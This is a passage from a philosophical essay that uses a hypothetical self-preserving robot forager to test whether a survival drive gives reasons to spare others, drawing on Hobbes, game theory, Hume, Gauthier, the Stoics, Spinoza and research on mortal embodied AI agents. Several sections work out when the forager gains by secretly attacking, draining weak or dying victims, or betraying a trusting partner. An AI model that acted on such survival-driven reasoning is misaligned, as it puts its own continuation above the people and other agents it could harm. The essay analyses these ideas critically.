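Hobbes's third law of nature is that people should keep their covenants, meaning agreements that involve trust. He imagines an objector, the "Foole", who argues that each person is responsible for his own survival, so it can't be against reason to break a covenant when doing so benefits him. Suppose the neighbour let the forager charge first yesterday in exchange for its promise to stand aside today. The forager already has its charge, so the Foole would ask why it should stand aside now.

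Hobbes limits the question before he answers it. He isn't defending people who perform first and hope for the best. The reply in *Of Other Lawes of Nature* covers only cases where one party has already performed, or where some power will make both of them perform. It makes two points:

1. If an act tends towards the agent's destruction on everything that the agent can foresee, a lucky accident that makes it turn out well doesn't make it a reasonable act.
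2. In a condition of war, nobody can survive alone, so everyone needs confederates. Anyone who breaks a covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him. A group will then take him in, or keep him, only by mistake, and he can't reasonably count on their mistakes to keep him safe.

The second point is persuasive when expulsion means death. If breaking the agreement would gain the forager 2 days, but exclusion from every later arrangement would lose it 100, breaking the agreement leaves it worse off on average when the chance of exposure is above 2 per cent.

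However, people can learn something about an agent from a broken covenant only if they know about it. Hobbes can hardly deny that people can act in secret, since his case for equality relied partly on secret plots. It can also be reasonable to rely on other people's mistakes. A swindler who has gone unsuspected for thirty years has good evidence that his neighbours aren't very observant. Hobbes discusses a case that seems even harder for him, in which someone breaks faith to seize a kingdom and so no longer needs to fear anybody. He replies that a rebel can't reasonably expect to succeed, and that if he did, others would learn from his example to rebel against him. This is probably good advice for most rebels, but some have had an excellent chance of success.

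*The Fool's Heart and Hobbes' Head*, an article on this passage, observes that the Foole's views differ very little from Hobbes's. Both judge an agreement by whether keeping it preserves the agent, and they disagree mainly about the likely consequences of breaking it. If the Foole predicts those consequences correctly in a particular case, Hobbes can give him no other reason to keep the agreement.

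### How likely must another meeting be?

We can use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, to calculate when peace is the better choice for an agent. In the earlier meeting at the charging post, suppose that attacking a peaceful partner now adds five days instead of two, because the attacker gets all of the neighbour's charge. The forager's possible gains, in days of added life expectancy, are as follows, and the neighbour's are the same with the roles reversed.

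| | Neighbour keeps the peace | Neighbour attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Forager keeps the peace** | 3 | 0 |
| **Forager attacks** | 5 | 1 |

If the machines will meet only once, the forager does better by attacking, whatever the neighbour does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The same is true for the neighbour, so they attack each other and gain one day each, when they could have had three.

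Now suppose that after each meeting there is a chance *w* that they will meet again. Suppose also that the neighbour keeps the peace until the forager attacks it, and then attacks at every later meeting. A forager that always keeps the peace gains 3 days now, 3 more with probability *w*, 3 more with probability *w*², and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). A forager that attacks at the first meeting gains 5 days, but then only 1 day at each later meeting, for a total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Peace is at least as good when

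3/(1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − *w*) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4*w*, so *w* must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. The forager must have at least an even chance of meeting the neighbour again.

| Chance of meeting again | Total from keeping the peace | Total from attacking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 days | 5.7 days |
| 0.5 | 6.0 days | 6.0 days |
| 0.6 | 7.5 days | 6.5 days |

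By attacking, the forager gains two extra days immediately but loses two days at every later meeting. If the chance of another meeting is 0.4 each time, it can expect an average of two-thirds of a later meeting, so it loses less than it gains and the loss doesn't deter it. If the chance is 0.6, it can expect one and a half later meetings and an average loss of three days, so it does better by not attacking.

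These totals depend on the neighbour's policy. If the neighbour attacks every time, whatever the forager does, the forager gains nothing by keeping the peace, however often they meet. Two machines that both expect war therefore each have a reason to keep fighting, even at a chance of 0.99. Frequent meetings make an existing peace worth keeping, but they aren't enough to start one. This fits Hobbes's rule that each person should lay down his weapons only when others do so too.

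The model also treats the chance of another meeting as fixed, although it may depend on what the forager does now. If the forager has 2 per cent charge left and no live post within reach, it will die if it spares the neighbour, and then it has no later meetings to lose. So this reason for sparing others is weakest when the forager is close to dying.

### Secret attacks, last meetings and weak victims

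An agent benefits from keeping the peace in the repeated game because a neighbour it attacks will know who did it, will probably meet the agent again, and can hit back. Philosophers have imagined cases in which one or another of these conditions doesn't hold.

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon suggests that a just man with such a ring would act like an unjust one, and he challenges Socrates to show that justice is worth having even when injustice would go undetected.

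David Hume gives a version without magic in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751). He describes a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is usually the best policy and generally follows it, but breaks the rule when he can gain a lot without doing much damage to society or its arrangements. Hume admits that it would be hard to find an answer that would satisfy someone who reasons this way. He mentions that knaves often overreach and get caught, and that they lose their peace of mind and sense of integrity. But the first point is a reason to be more careful, and the second matters only to someone who already values integrity, which the forager doesn't.

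How much secrecy the forager needs depends on how likely it is to meet its neighbour again. If that chance is 0.6, a single attack gains the forager 2 days, but the forager loses 3 if the neighbour discovers who did it. The attack therefore benefits the forager only if the chance of discovery is less than two-thirds. If the chance of meeting again is 0.9, the forager loses 18 days if discovered, so the attack benefits it only if the chance of discovery is less than one in nine. A long future makes the knave more cautious, but he still has reason to attack when he is sure enough of getting away with it.

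If the forager knows that a meeting is the last, it has nothing to lose by attacking. This can give it a reason to attack at earlier meetings too. Suppose both machines know that the territory will close after their tenth meeting. Both have a reason to attack at the tenth, so neither can secure peace there by holding back at the ninth. Both therefore have a reason to attack at the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting. A sovereign could prevent this by punishing every attack, even one at the last meeting, by more than the two days the attacker gains. But the sovereign would have to find out about the attack, so this doesn't help against the ring.

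The self-preservation case for sparing others weakens most when the victim can't retaliate. Hume imagines rational creatures living among us who are so much weaker in body and mind that they could never make us feel the effects of their resentment. He says a sense of humanity would bind us to treat them gently, but justice would not restrain us. He thinks people are plainly in this position with regard to animals. Hume traces this sense of humanity to sympathy, which isn't part of the forager's drive.

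In the game, the forager gains five days each time it attacks a neighbour that can't retaliate. Attacking at every meeting is worth 5/(1 − *w*) days, always more than the 3/(1 − *w*) from keeping the peace. If the chance of meeting again, *w*, is 0.6, attacking yields 12.5 days and peace yields 7.5. A higher chance of meeting again gives the forager a reason to keep the peace with an equal, but it also increases what the forager gains by exploiting a weak neighbour.

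The same problem arises with any victim that the forager can destroy in one attack. The forager drains the neighbour completely, and a dead machine can't retaliate. The forager could still lose out if the neighbour was useful alive, for example by helping to keep the posts running. But if the forager would gain three days or more at each later visit by having the post to itself, killing the neighbour gains it two days now without any later loss. Only retaliation by others could then deter it, which is why Hobbes relied so heavily on confederates.

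Slate Star Codex's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) raises the same difficulty about attempts to base morality on an agreement that selfish people would sign. A king can oppress many people and almost none of them can oppress him, so he may see no reason to sign. Hobbes can reply that kings also have to sleep, and that weak people can combine against them. He also has a law that people should acknowledge others as equals even if nature has made them unequal, because he thinks people who consider themselves equal won't make peace on any other terms.

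Hobbes's reply works for subjects who can refuse to make peace and cause trouble if they do, so it doesn't cover a newborn baby or a hedgehog. Parents may fight for the baby, and an angry householder may chase a forager away from the hedgehog, which gives the forager a reason to keep its distance. But these defenders usually act out of concern for the baby or the hedgehog, and their own self-preservation doesn't explain that concern. There is no instrumental reason to spare a victim that has neither strength nor defenders.

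### Gauthier's reply

Gauthier thought that Hobbes had missed a better answer to the Foole. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argues that we should ask which disposition benefits an agent most before asking which act does so on a given occasion. He compares two kinds of agent. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever is best for itself, given what it expects others to do. A constrained maximiser keeps to fair and mutually beneficial arrangements with others who are disposed to do the same, even when it could gain by cheating them. If it thinks it is dealing with a straightforward maximiser, it behaves like one too.

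If nobody can tell constrained maximisers from straightforward ones, the straightforward ones seem to do better. *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained* (Esmaeili, 2021) sets out this argument and Gauthier's answer to it. Suppose half of the machines are constrained maximisers and the rest are straightforward. A straightforward machine would gain five days from each constrained machine and one day from each straightforward one, averaging three. A constrained machine would gain three days from each of its own kind and one from each of the rest, averaging two. Gauthier answers that constrained maximisers wouldn't cooperate with a machine they knew to be straightforward. If all dispositions are visible, a straightforward machine gains only one day from every other machine, while a constrained machine still averages two.

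Real agents are somewhere in between. Gauthier calls them translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions with more success than guesswork but without certainty. He then uses three probabilities:

- *r* is the chance that a randomly chosen agent is a constrained maximiser.
- *p* is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet will recognise each other and cooperate.
- *q* is the chance that a constrained maximiser will fail to recognise a straightforward one that does recognise it, and so will be exploited.

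He scales the payoffs so that exploiting someone is worth 1 and being exploited is worth 0. Mutual cooperation is worth *u″* and mutual non-cooperation *u′*. A constrained maximiser can then expect *u′* + *rp*(*u″* − *u′*) − (1 − *r*)*qu′*. It starts from the value of non-cooperation, adds what it gains with its own kind, and subtracts what it loses to cheats. A straightforward maximiser can expect *u′* + *rq*(1 − *u′*), because it gains only when it exploits someone. The constrained disposition is therefore better when

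*p*/*q* > (1 − *u′*)/(*u″* − *u′*) + (1 − *r*)*u′*/[*r*(*u″* − *u′*)].

Dividing the forager's payoffs by five gives *u″* = 0.6 and *u′* = 0.2. If half of the machines are constrained, the right-hand side is 2 + 0.5, so constrained maximisers must be more than 2.5 times as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled by a cheat. Suppose the probability of recognition, *p*, is 0.6 and the probability of being fooled, *q*, is 0.2, a ratio of 3. The constrained forager can then expect 1.5 days from a meeting and the straightforward one 1.4. If cheats become harder to spot and *q* rises to 0.3, the figures are 1.45 and 1.6, so the straightforward forager does better. If only a tenth of the machines are constrained, the ratio has to be above 6.5.

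This argument improves on Hobbes's reply in that it doesn't require the forager to expect another meeting with the same neighbour. The forager benefits from how the neighbour judges its disposition before either of them acts, so the argument can apply to a single meeting, or to one where the forager could cheat safely once the neighbour had trusted it. Gauthier adds that agents ought to get better at judging each other's sincerity, since constraint benefits only those who can do so.

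But the formula takes *r*, the proportion of constrained maximisers, as given. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, argues that Gauthier's reasoning applies only to a single actor joining a population of simple rule-followers who aren't rational actors. If all the foragers chose their dispositions at the same time, *r* would depend on their choices, and none of them could observe it before choosing.

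It is also unclear whether Gauthier's argument supports making fair bargains or only keeping the bargains one has made. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, discusses an objection by Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman to the step from keeping bargains to making fair ones. Gauthier thinks that a rational agent will cooperate only for a fair share, because anyone known to accept less will attract partners who demand more. Kraus and Coleman reply that if most others hold out for fair shares, greedy partners will stay rare anyway, so a single agent can make more deals by accepting unfair offers as well as fair ones. But if everyone does this, agents gain by being greedy. Koons suggests that fair agents should also refuse to deal with anyone who accepts unfair terms, or who deals with people who do. This can make fairness stable once enough agents have adopted it, but it doesn't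 explain why the first agent should.

Weak victims remain unprotected. As Koons explains, Gauthier requires that everyone would be worse off under universal injustice than under universal justice. Someone who can take what he likes from creatures that can't resist may not be worse off under injustice. Gauthier measures the benefits of cooperation from a starting point without coercion, so whatever a king has gained by force doesn't count. But a king who lives well on those gains needs a reason to accept that starting point, and his own survival may not give him one.

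### From a useful disposition to a rational act

Suppose that Gauthier's condition holds and the forager would do well to become a constrained maximiser. In *Two Gauthiers?*, MacIntosh divides Gauthier's argument into two steps: it is rational to acquire this disposition because of its benefits, and once an agent has it, it is rational to act on it towards others who share it. Many critics accept the first step but reject the second.

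Suppose the forager has acquired the disposition and the neighbour has correctly recognised it. The neighbour opens its casing to share charge, leaving its battery exposed. They will never meet again, and no other machine will find out what happens. The forager has already gained all it can from its disposition here. It can keep the peace and get three days, or attack and get five. If its only reasons come from its own survival, they seem to favour the attack.

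An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) shows why a good reason to acquire a disposition may not be a reason to act on it. An armed robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him completely irrational for a while, so threats no longer influence him and the robber has no reason to keep making them. Taking the drug was rational, but if the man then smashes his own furniture, it doesn't follow that smashing it is rational.

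Gauthier answers by changing the standard for judging acts. He holds that when the outcome depends on what others choose, a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition that is best for the agent to have. By that standard, the forager acts rationally when it leaves the exposed battery alone. He can fairly say that agents who judge each act separately end up worse off by their own standards, because translucent partners won't trust them. But the disadvantage of being such an agent doesn't show that three days would serve its survival better than five when it can freely choose between them.

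The forager might have a further reason to spare its neighbour if attacking would change the forager itself. One betrayal could weaken its disposition or leave visible marks, making future partners less willing to trust it. That would be a good instrumental reason, but it depends on there being future partners, so it is the same reason as in the repeated game. It disappears if the forager is about to leave the territory for good.

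Koons notes that Gauthier also assumes agents can change how they make decisions. The forager can't, but its builder could install the constrained disposition. The forager would then leave the exposed battery alone even at a last meeting, and it might outlive a machine that attacked whenever attacking was to its advantage. If Gauthier's critics are right, though, this disposition gives the forager only a motive to spare its neighbour. Like the radio man's disposition, it doesn't supply a reason by itself, and at a last meeting the forager's own survival doesn't supply one either.

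## Can the self that is preserved come to include others?

At their last meeting, the forager's own survival gave it no reason to spare a neighbour with an exposed battery. That result assumed the forager had only one machine to preserve. If the neighbour could become part of what the forager maintains, the forager would damage itself by draining the neighbour's battery, and step 3 would no longer depend on threats or later meetings.

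The Stoics, Spinoza and a recent group of researchers on artificial agents have each argued, in some form, that the self an agent preserves can come to include others. To test their arguments, suppose the forager has as little incentive as possible to spare its victim. A stranger, a machine of another make, is lying in a ditch with half its charge left, and the forager's plug fits it, so the forager could take that charge. The forager can't predict what the stranger will do. The stranger does nothing to keep the posts running and will leave the territory for good tomorrow.

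### From the newborn to the human race

In *De Finibus*, Cicero has the Roman statesman Cato explain the ethics of the Stoics, a school of philosophers that began in Athens around 300 BC. Cato starts with a newborn animal, which seeks what keeps it healthy and avoids the opposite before it has felt any pleasure or pain. He argues that it wouldn't do this unless it were fond of its own condition and afraid of destruction, and that it couldn't have these desires without some awareness of itself. He concludes that love of self supplies the first impulse to act.

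The Stoics' term for this attachment is *oikeiosis*, an animal's recognition of something as its own and as a fit object of its care. Jacob Klein, in *The Stoic Argument from Oikeiōsis*, explains that the related adjective applies to whatever belongs to someone by kinship, such as a daughter, or by possession, such as a field. He also quotes an ancient report of an argument by Chrysippus, an early head of the school. Chrysippus thought it unlikely that nature, when it made the animal, set it against itself or left it indifferent to itself, so he concluded that nature attached the animal to itself.

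The animal feels attached to its constitution, roughly the set of capacities it was born with. The Stoics denied that its first impulse is towards pleasure, which they considered a by-product. Seneca's example is a toddler who keeps struggling to stand even though it hurts, because its body is made for walking.

In Cicero's dialogue, Cato says that concern for others begins with parents' love for their children, and he traces all of human society back to it. He argues that nature would be inconsistent if it wanted animals to have offspring but didn't care whether anyone loved them. He says nature moves powerful people, such as Hercules, to protect the human race, just as it moves bulls to defend their calves against lions. He also compares society to our limbs, which we use before we learn what they are for. Cato denies that people value justice only because it is useful, so his argument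 is not an early version of Hobbes's.

A bull that charges a lion to defend its calf risks the life that its first attachment, to itself, protects. Its love for the calf can hardly be an extension of that attachment unless the calf already counts as part of the bull, and Cicero's Cato doesn't argue that it does. He treats parental love as something else that nature has provided, added to self-preservation rather than resulting from it.

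Hierocles, a Stoic of the second century AD, describes how concern might spread beyond the family. In *Hierocles On Relatives*, he imagines each person at the centre of a series of circles. The smallest contains the person's own mind and body, the next adds their closest family, and the larger ones add more distant relatives, fellow citizens and finally the whole human race. He tells his readers to draw the outer circles inwards, for instance by calling their cousins brothers and their uncles fathers.

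Hierocles wouldn't need to give this advice if the attachment spread by itself. He admits that we naturally feel less goodwill towards more distant relatives, and asks us to make up some of the difference by effort. But he doesn't explain here why someone who cares only about the innermost circle should want to make that effort. He may have tried to do so elsewhere. *Hierocles the Stoic* (Ramelli, 2009) collects the excerpts along with his *Elements of Ethics*, which begins with animals' perception of themselves, but the surviving copy of the *Elements* has a long gap just where Hierocles turns to human development.

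### Two wise people and a shipwreck

The Stoics based justice on oikeiosis. An anonymous ancient commentator on Plato's *Theaetetus* thought this could not work, because it would require people to feel as attached to the most distant foreigner as they do to themselves, and plainly nobody does. We don't even feel equally attached to all the parts of our own bodies, since we would much rather lose a finger than an eye.

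The commentator supports this with a story that the Stoics' opponents in Plato's Academy had already used. A ship sinks with two wise people aboard, and only one of them can survive. If each feels even slightly more attached to himself than to the other, each has a stronger reason to save himself, and the equality that justice requires is lost. He concludes that justice must come instead from our becoming like God.

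This is a good objection to basing equal treatment on attachment, but it doesn't show that a weaker attachment gives us no reason to spare others. If the forager felt a hundredth as attached to the stranger as to itself, it would have some reason to leave the stranger's battery alone, and at 85 per cent charge that reason might be enough. The Stoics still have to explain why the forager would feel any attachment to the stranger.

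### What the Stoics thought the connection was

According to Jacob Klein, modern scholars also disagree about whether and how the Stoics connected the self-regarding and other-regarding parts of their theory. He divides the interpretations into two main groups.

Max Pohlenz, Simon Pembroke and Brad Inwood think that the impulse to preserve oneself lasts throughout life but changes form. An infant preserves itself as an animal, while a sage, the Stoics' ideally wise person, preserves herself as a rational being, which means doing what a rational being should do. This account connects the sage's motive to the newborn's, but it doesn't explain why she should care about anyone else's reason. Pohlenz thought that concern for one's own reason becomes concern for the reason that pervades the universe. Gisela Striker replied that being concerned about my glass of water doesn't make me concerned about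 yours, or about all the water there is.

Klein answers Striker on the Stoics' behalf. The Stoics thought that *pneuma*, the mixture of air and fire that makes up our souls, was a single continuous thing, unlike the water in the universe. If they were right, my reason and yours are parts of one thing, and the comparison with separate glasses of water fails. But few people now accept the physics, and without it Striker's objection seems decisive.

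Striker herself, Nicholas White and Michael Frede belong to the other group. They think that a sage's original self-concern gives way to a love of the rational order of nature. On Frede's reading, the sage doesn't even prefer her own survival to somebody else's. She could then behave well in the shipwreck, but not because of her drive to survive, which no longer guides her. Klein objects that this view makes it hard to see why the Stoics had so much to say about newborn animals. Inwood has suggested that they grafted attachment to others onto the theory later.

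Klein's own solution is that the first impulse aims to preserve the animal's leading faculty, the part of its soul that controls its perceptions and impulses, and not simply to keep the animal alive. He thinks this faculty works as a template for everything appropriate to that kind of animal. A hen runs from predators because it has a vulnerable body, and a pea crab cooperates with the shellfish it lives in because it has a pea crab's constitution. If human beings have a social constitution, helping others is as much a part of preserving it as eating is.

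This closes the gap in the Stoic theory, but only for animals that nature has already made social. The forager's constitution consists of a battery, wheels, a map and a target charge, and preserving all of these perfectly would not involve doing anything for a neighbour. A constitution can also make others appropriate in quite a different way. Klein takes from Tad Brennan the example of a newly hatched chick, which is *oikeion* to its mother and also to a hawk. The hawk recognises the chick as something that suits its nature, but we wouldn't say that it cares for the chick. (Rousseau avoided these difficulties by giving pity a natural source separate from self-love.)

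### Spinoza's two routes to others

Baruch Spinoza, the seventeenth-century Dutch philosopher, based his theory of motivation on an even more general form of self-preservation. In part 3 of his *Ethics*, he holds that each thing strives, as far as it can, "to persevere in its being". He calls this striving *conatus* and identifies it with the thing's actual essence, so it isn't one drive among several, and a person can't lose it without ceasing to exist. Spinoza nevertheless thinks that people come to want good things for others, and he describes two ways this happens.

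The first is the imitation of affects, or emotions. Spinoza thinks we imagine outside things through changes in our own bodies. If I imagine a body like mine undergoing something, my body changes in a similar way, so I feel something like what I take the other person to feel, even if I had no feelings about them before. Seeing someone suffer therefore makes me sad. Spinoza calls this sadness pity, and he calls the desire to help that it produces benevolence.

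An engineer could build something similar by making the forager's own gauge drop whenever it saw the neighbour's low-battery light. This would be a coupling, meaning that another agent's bad condition registers as a disturbance in one's own. The forager could then restore its reading by giving the neighbour some charge, but it could also do so by turning its camera away. If its only aim were to restore the reading, it would choose whichever used less energy.

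Imitation can also set people against each other. Spinoza says that if we imagine someone enjoying a thing that only one person can have, we come to want it ourselves by imitating their enjoyment, and so we will try to stop them from having it. He traces compassion and envy to the same feature of human nature. If only one working post were left in the territory, a forager that imitated its neighbour's desires would have a new motive for attacking that neighbour.

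Spinoza's second route goes through reason. His argument in part 4 runs roughly as follows.

1. People who live by reason agree in nature with one another.
2. Whatever agrees with our nature is good for us, so nothing is more useful to a person than other people who live by reason.
3. The highest good of such people is understanding, which everyone can enjoy equally.
4. So people who live by reason want for others the good that they seek for themselves.

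Step 3 rules out one source of conflict. If I learn a proof in geometry, there is no less of it for you. But the fact that you can share a good without leaving less for me doesn't give me a reason to help you get it. That reason seems to come from the claim in step 2 that your being rational is useful to me. If so, the argument again gives only an instrumental reason, though a more high-minded one than Hobbes's. The argument also depends on the agent's highest good being something like understanding. The forager's highest good is charge, and whatever it takes from a battery is no longer available to the neighbour.

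### Where a desire comes from and what it is for

Many readers of Spinoza consider him a psychological egoist. Steven Nadler calls Spinoza's egoism "unadulterated and exceptionless", since on Spinoza's account every desire comes from a person's striving to preserve themselves. Steinberg (2025), in *Spinoza's Motivational Pluralism*, argues that this reading confuses the origin of a desire with its object.

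Steinberg's case rests on Spinoza's definition of desire. A desire is a person's striving once something has affected it and directed it at a particular thing. Suppose thinking about coffee gives me joy. My general striving then takes the specific form of wanting coffee. I want the coffee itself, and I need not be thinking about my survival or even about the joy, which is part of how I think of the coffee rather than a second thing I want. Similarly, someone who loves their dog wants the dog to be well.

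Steinberg also separates two forms of psychological egoism that readers often run together. The first says that people want only their own welfare for its own sake. Spinoza's examples of obsessive people count against this, because the miser wants money for its own sake and the ambitious person wants honour, even when these do them no good. The second allows that people want many things for their own sake, but says that they always want them for their own benefit. Steinberg objects that Spinoza divides rational desires into tenacity, the desire to preserve oneself, and nobility, the desire to help others and join them in friendship. The two differ only in whom they are meant to benefit, so the division would be pointless if everyone ultimately acted for themselves.

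Pity provides another argument. Spinoza thinks that people who pity someone often want to relieve that person's suffering. If they wanted only to get rid of their own sadness, they could walk away. He defines benevolence as a desire to do good to the person we pity.

Nadler's reply draws on Don Garrett, who says that Spinoza can accept altruism as a phenomenon while tracing its causes to each person's effort to preserve themselves. Steinberg agrees about the causes but thinks Nadler commits a genetic fallacy by inferring what a thing is like from its origin. Beethoven lived in messy rooms, but it doesn't follow that his symphonies are disorderly. Steinberg is right about the inference, because a desire to help a neighbour could develop out of a drive to survive and still be a desire for the neighbour's good.

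This removes an objection to the idea that self-preservation could widen into concern for others, but doesn't show that it will. The same striving produces benevolence in one person and greed in another, depending on what affects it, such as the sight of someone like them in pain.

Steinberg also reads Spinoza as more of an egoist than his criticism of Nadler might suggest. He calls Spinoza a "constitutive egoist", meaning that every desire is a way of striving to persevere and so has perseverance as its built-in aim, whatever the person has in mind. He compares this with a thirsty person reaching for a glass of water. They are reaching for H₂O, even if they have never heard of hydrogen, but the water's chemical composition doesn't explain why they reach for it. On his reading, what counts as good for a person depends on the built-in aim, not on what they consciously want.

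This makes Spinoza a pluralist about motives but something closer to an egoist about reasons. He can allow that a forager might want the neighbour to stay charged for the neighbour's own sake. But if giving up charge made the forager less able to persevere, that desire would work against its own built-in aim, and it is hard to see how Spinoza could defend it. He does say that a free person wouldn't act treacherously even to escape death, which suggests that persevering in one's being means more than staying alive. But he argues for this by saying that if reason recommended treachery to anyone, it would have to recommend it to everyone, and that argument relies on consistency, not on the striving alone.

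### Useful partners and a larger self

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) use Spinoza's conatus in a proposal for artificial agents, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They argue that machines might come to care for others if they had bodies that could be damaged and permanently stop working. Such an agent is part of the world it acts in, so events can change its sensors, its limbs and even how it makes decisions. It is also mortal, meaning it can enter a terminal state that none of its actions can get it out of.

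An agent that wants to avoid terminal states for as long as possible should keep its options open. Christov-Moore and colleagues measure this by *empowerment*, which is roughly how much an agent's actions can influence what happens later. In the simplest case, where every action has a definite result, an agent that can bring about *n* distinguishable outcomes has an empowerment of log₂ *n* bits. If the forager can reach sixteen different situations by this evening, its empowerment is log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A dead forager has only one possible future, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits.

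One of Christov-Moore and colleagues' two claims about other agents is that partners are useful. Suppose the forager can reach sixteen situations (4 bits) while the neighbour keeps the eastern posts running, but only eight (3 bits) without it. The neighbour then adds one bit to the forager's options, so the forager has a reason to protect it and perhaps repair it. Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents can also gain options by restricting others, but think this often backfires in the long run, because cooperating agents can reach futures that none of them could reach alone.

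This is an instrumental reason, much like those in the repeated game. If draining the neighbour would let the forager reach thirty-two situations, or 5 bits, over whatever period it cares about, the same calculation favours draining it. Changing the goal from charge to options makes the forager more far-sighted, but doesn't make it value the neighbour for the neighbour's own sake.

The other claim is that the self can expand. An embodied agent never completely controls its own body, since a wheel may jam or a sensor may drift. Christov-Moore and colleagues infer that the boundary between self and world depends not only on control but also on what the agent can predict and coordinate with. An agent may therefore include another agent's states in its model of itself, and so in what it tries to preserve, if those states are reliable and fit well with its own future. The researchers suggest that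 something similar happens when social animals quickly bond with others that move in step with them.

If this is right, the forager could maintain the neighbour's charge as it maintains its own, without first working out what the neighbour contributes. That would improve on protecting the neighbour only because it is useful. But Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that this is possible without demonstrating it experimentally, and they leave the question of whether care for others results to future work. In one simulation they cite, agents helped a partner only when the partner's condition affected their own drive, not when they could merely observe it.

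An agent can also model something as part of itself without wanting it to do well. The forager can predict its own rust very accurately, but it has no drive to preserve it. Predicting a state accurately doesn't make that state a target for regulation, so the target has to come from somewhere else.

Even if reliable things do enter the self, they needn't have a good of their own. A charging post stays where it is and does the same thing every day, so by this standard it belongs in the self more than a neighbour that wanders about. A neighbour is also more predictable if it has fewer options. A forager that locked its neighbour in a shed and let it out to service the posts would make it a more reliable partner, but would be treating it badly. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect agents to empower those they rely on, but giving an agent more choices may make it less reliable.

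### The stranger in the ditch

The second of these claims gives the forager the least reason to avoid harming the stranger. The stranger is neither coordinated with the forager nor reliable, so nothing would bring it into the forager's self-model. The first claim might provide a slightly stronger reason. Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that a mortal agent should be wary of irreversible acts, because in an open-ended world it can't foresee everything it will need. Destroying the stranger is irreversible, and the stranger might have proved useful.

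But this would be just as good a reason not to smash an unfamiliar rock. It is also a very weak reason here, since the stranger will be gone tomorrow and half a battery is worth having today. If the forager has only 2 per cent charge left, its own death is the irreversible event it most needs to prevent, so caution about losing options favours draining the stranger. Christov-Moore and colleagues hope that their approach will lead to concern for sentient life in general, but the mechanism they describe produces concern only for those who affect what the agent can do.

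Spinoza's imitation of affects can make us pity a stranger who is neither useful nor dependable, but only if we imagine them as like us. Spinoza doesn't deny that animals feel, but he says that we may use them as we please because their nature and emotions differ from ours. His account may therefore protect human strangers, but not animals. His argument from reason is narrower still, because it begins from people who live by reason. He adds that ignorant people are still people and can give human help when we need it, but this appeals to their usefulness again.

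The Stoic account works best when the stranger is human. Cicero's Cato says that being human is reason enough for others not to regard someone as alien. That covers people who are unreliable, foreign and of no use to anyone. But Cato also reports Chrysippus's view that everything other than gods and humans exists for their sake, so people can use animals without injustice. A being that lacked reason would fall outside Hierocles' outermost circle, however much it stood to lose.

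When the Stoics and Spinoza extend concern to strangers, they base it on a shared nature. But a drive to preserve oneself doesn't by itself make an agent respond to that shared nature. Two foragers with identical designs can still compete for the last post.

### Is caring for part of oneself caring for another?

Frim (2019), in *Impartiality or Oikeiôsis?*, defends the Stoics and Spinoza by arguing that we should help others because we no longer see them as "substantially 'other'". Self-concern then becomes the basis of benevolence rather than something we have to overcome. Philosophers such as Peter Singer instead ask us to give the interests of distant strangers the same weight as our own. Frim thinks that this makes helping look like a sacrifice for somebody separate from us, and leaves unclear what would motivate us to make it.

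Frim accepts that this requires monism, the view that everything is ultimately one. If monism is true, the stranger in the ditch easily passes the test, because nothing is separate from the agent. But the ditch, the charging post and the rust pass for the same reason, so we would still need to know which parts of the whole can be harmed.

Monism might also make it harder to object to harm. When a hungry person's body draws on its fat, it moves energy from one part of itself to another, and nobody thinks this wrongs the fat. If the forager and the stranger are parts of one thing, taking the stranger's energy could be a similar transfer. To explain why it isn't, we have to say that the stranger's loss matters to the stranger and that the forager's gain doesn't make up for it. But this treats them as separate in the way Frim's view was supposed to make unnecessary.

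A similar problem arises without monism. Being part of someone protects a thing only as far as the whole person needs it. A patient will willingly lose a gangrenous finger to survive. If the forager cares about the neighbour only as a part of itself, it should be equally willing to give up the neighbour when the neighbour becomes a burden. Moral concern would have to be for the neighbour's sake, but a patient doesn't keep even a healthy finger for the finger's sake.

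The Stoics faced the opposite difficulty when they tried to include others fully in the self. *To Benefit or Succeed* (Piñeros Glasscock 2025) examines two of their claims, that a virtuous person cultivates virtue in others and that her happiness is entirely up to her. The paper argues that, given their other commitments, the Stoics had good reason to think that happiness also requires other people's virtue. But then a sage could lose her happiness because a friend turned out badly, contrary to the second claim. If her happiness doesn't depend on how the friend turns out, the friend's good doesn't seem to be part of her own.

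However, someone can say "she is part of me", as parents often do about their children, without meaning that this is why the other person matters. Suppose a father's love for his daughter began with his seeing himself in her. She grows up quite unlike him, moves to another continent and stops calling. If he loved her only as an extension of himself, he should now care less about her happiness. If he still hopes that she will be happy after he dies, when he will have no self for her to be part of, then he wants it for her sake. Steinberg's point about Spinoza's desires applies to him too, since his concern may have started with himself without being about himself now.

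## Does consistency require an agent that values its own survival to value other lives?

Some philosophers think that an agent that counts its own destruction as bad but gives no weight to the destruction of others either contradicts itself or draws an arbitrary line, because others have as much to lose as it does. If they are right, step 3 doesn't require threats, useful partners or a wider self. The forager would need some relevant difference between its own battery and the stranger's before it could treat the loss of its own as bad and the stranger's as merely a source of energy.

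### Locke's "like reason"

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), the English philosopher John Locke argues that everyone has a duty to preserve himself and, "by the like reason", ought to preserve the rest of mankind as far as he can when his own preservation isn't at stake. Locke adds that no one may take away or damage another person's life, health, liberty or goods, except to punish an offender.

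Locke starts from a duty and not from a drive. He thinks that suicide is wrong, and he has just explained why. An all-powerful maker created people, so they are his property, and he made them to last for as long as he pleases. With this premise, the inference is easy:

1. Nobody may destroy God's property without God's permission.
2. I am God's property, so I may not destroy myself.
3. You are God's property too, so I may not destroy you.

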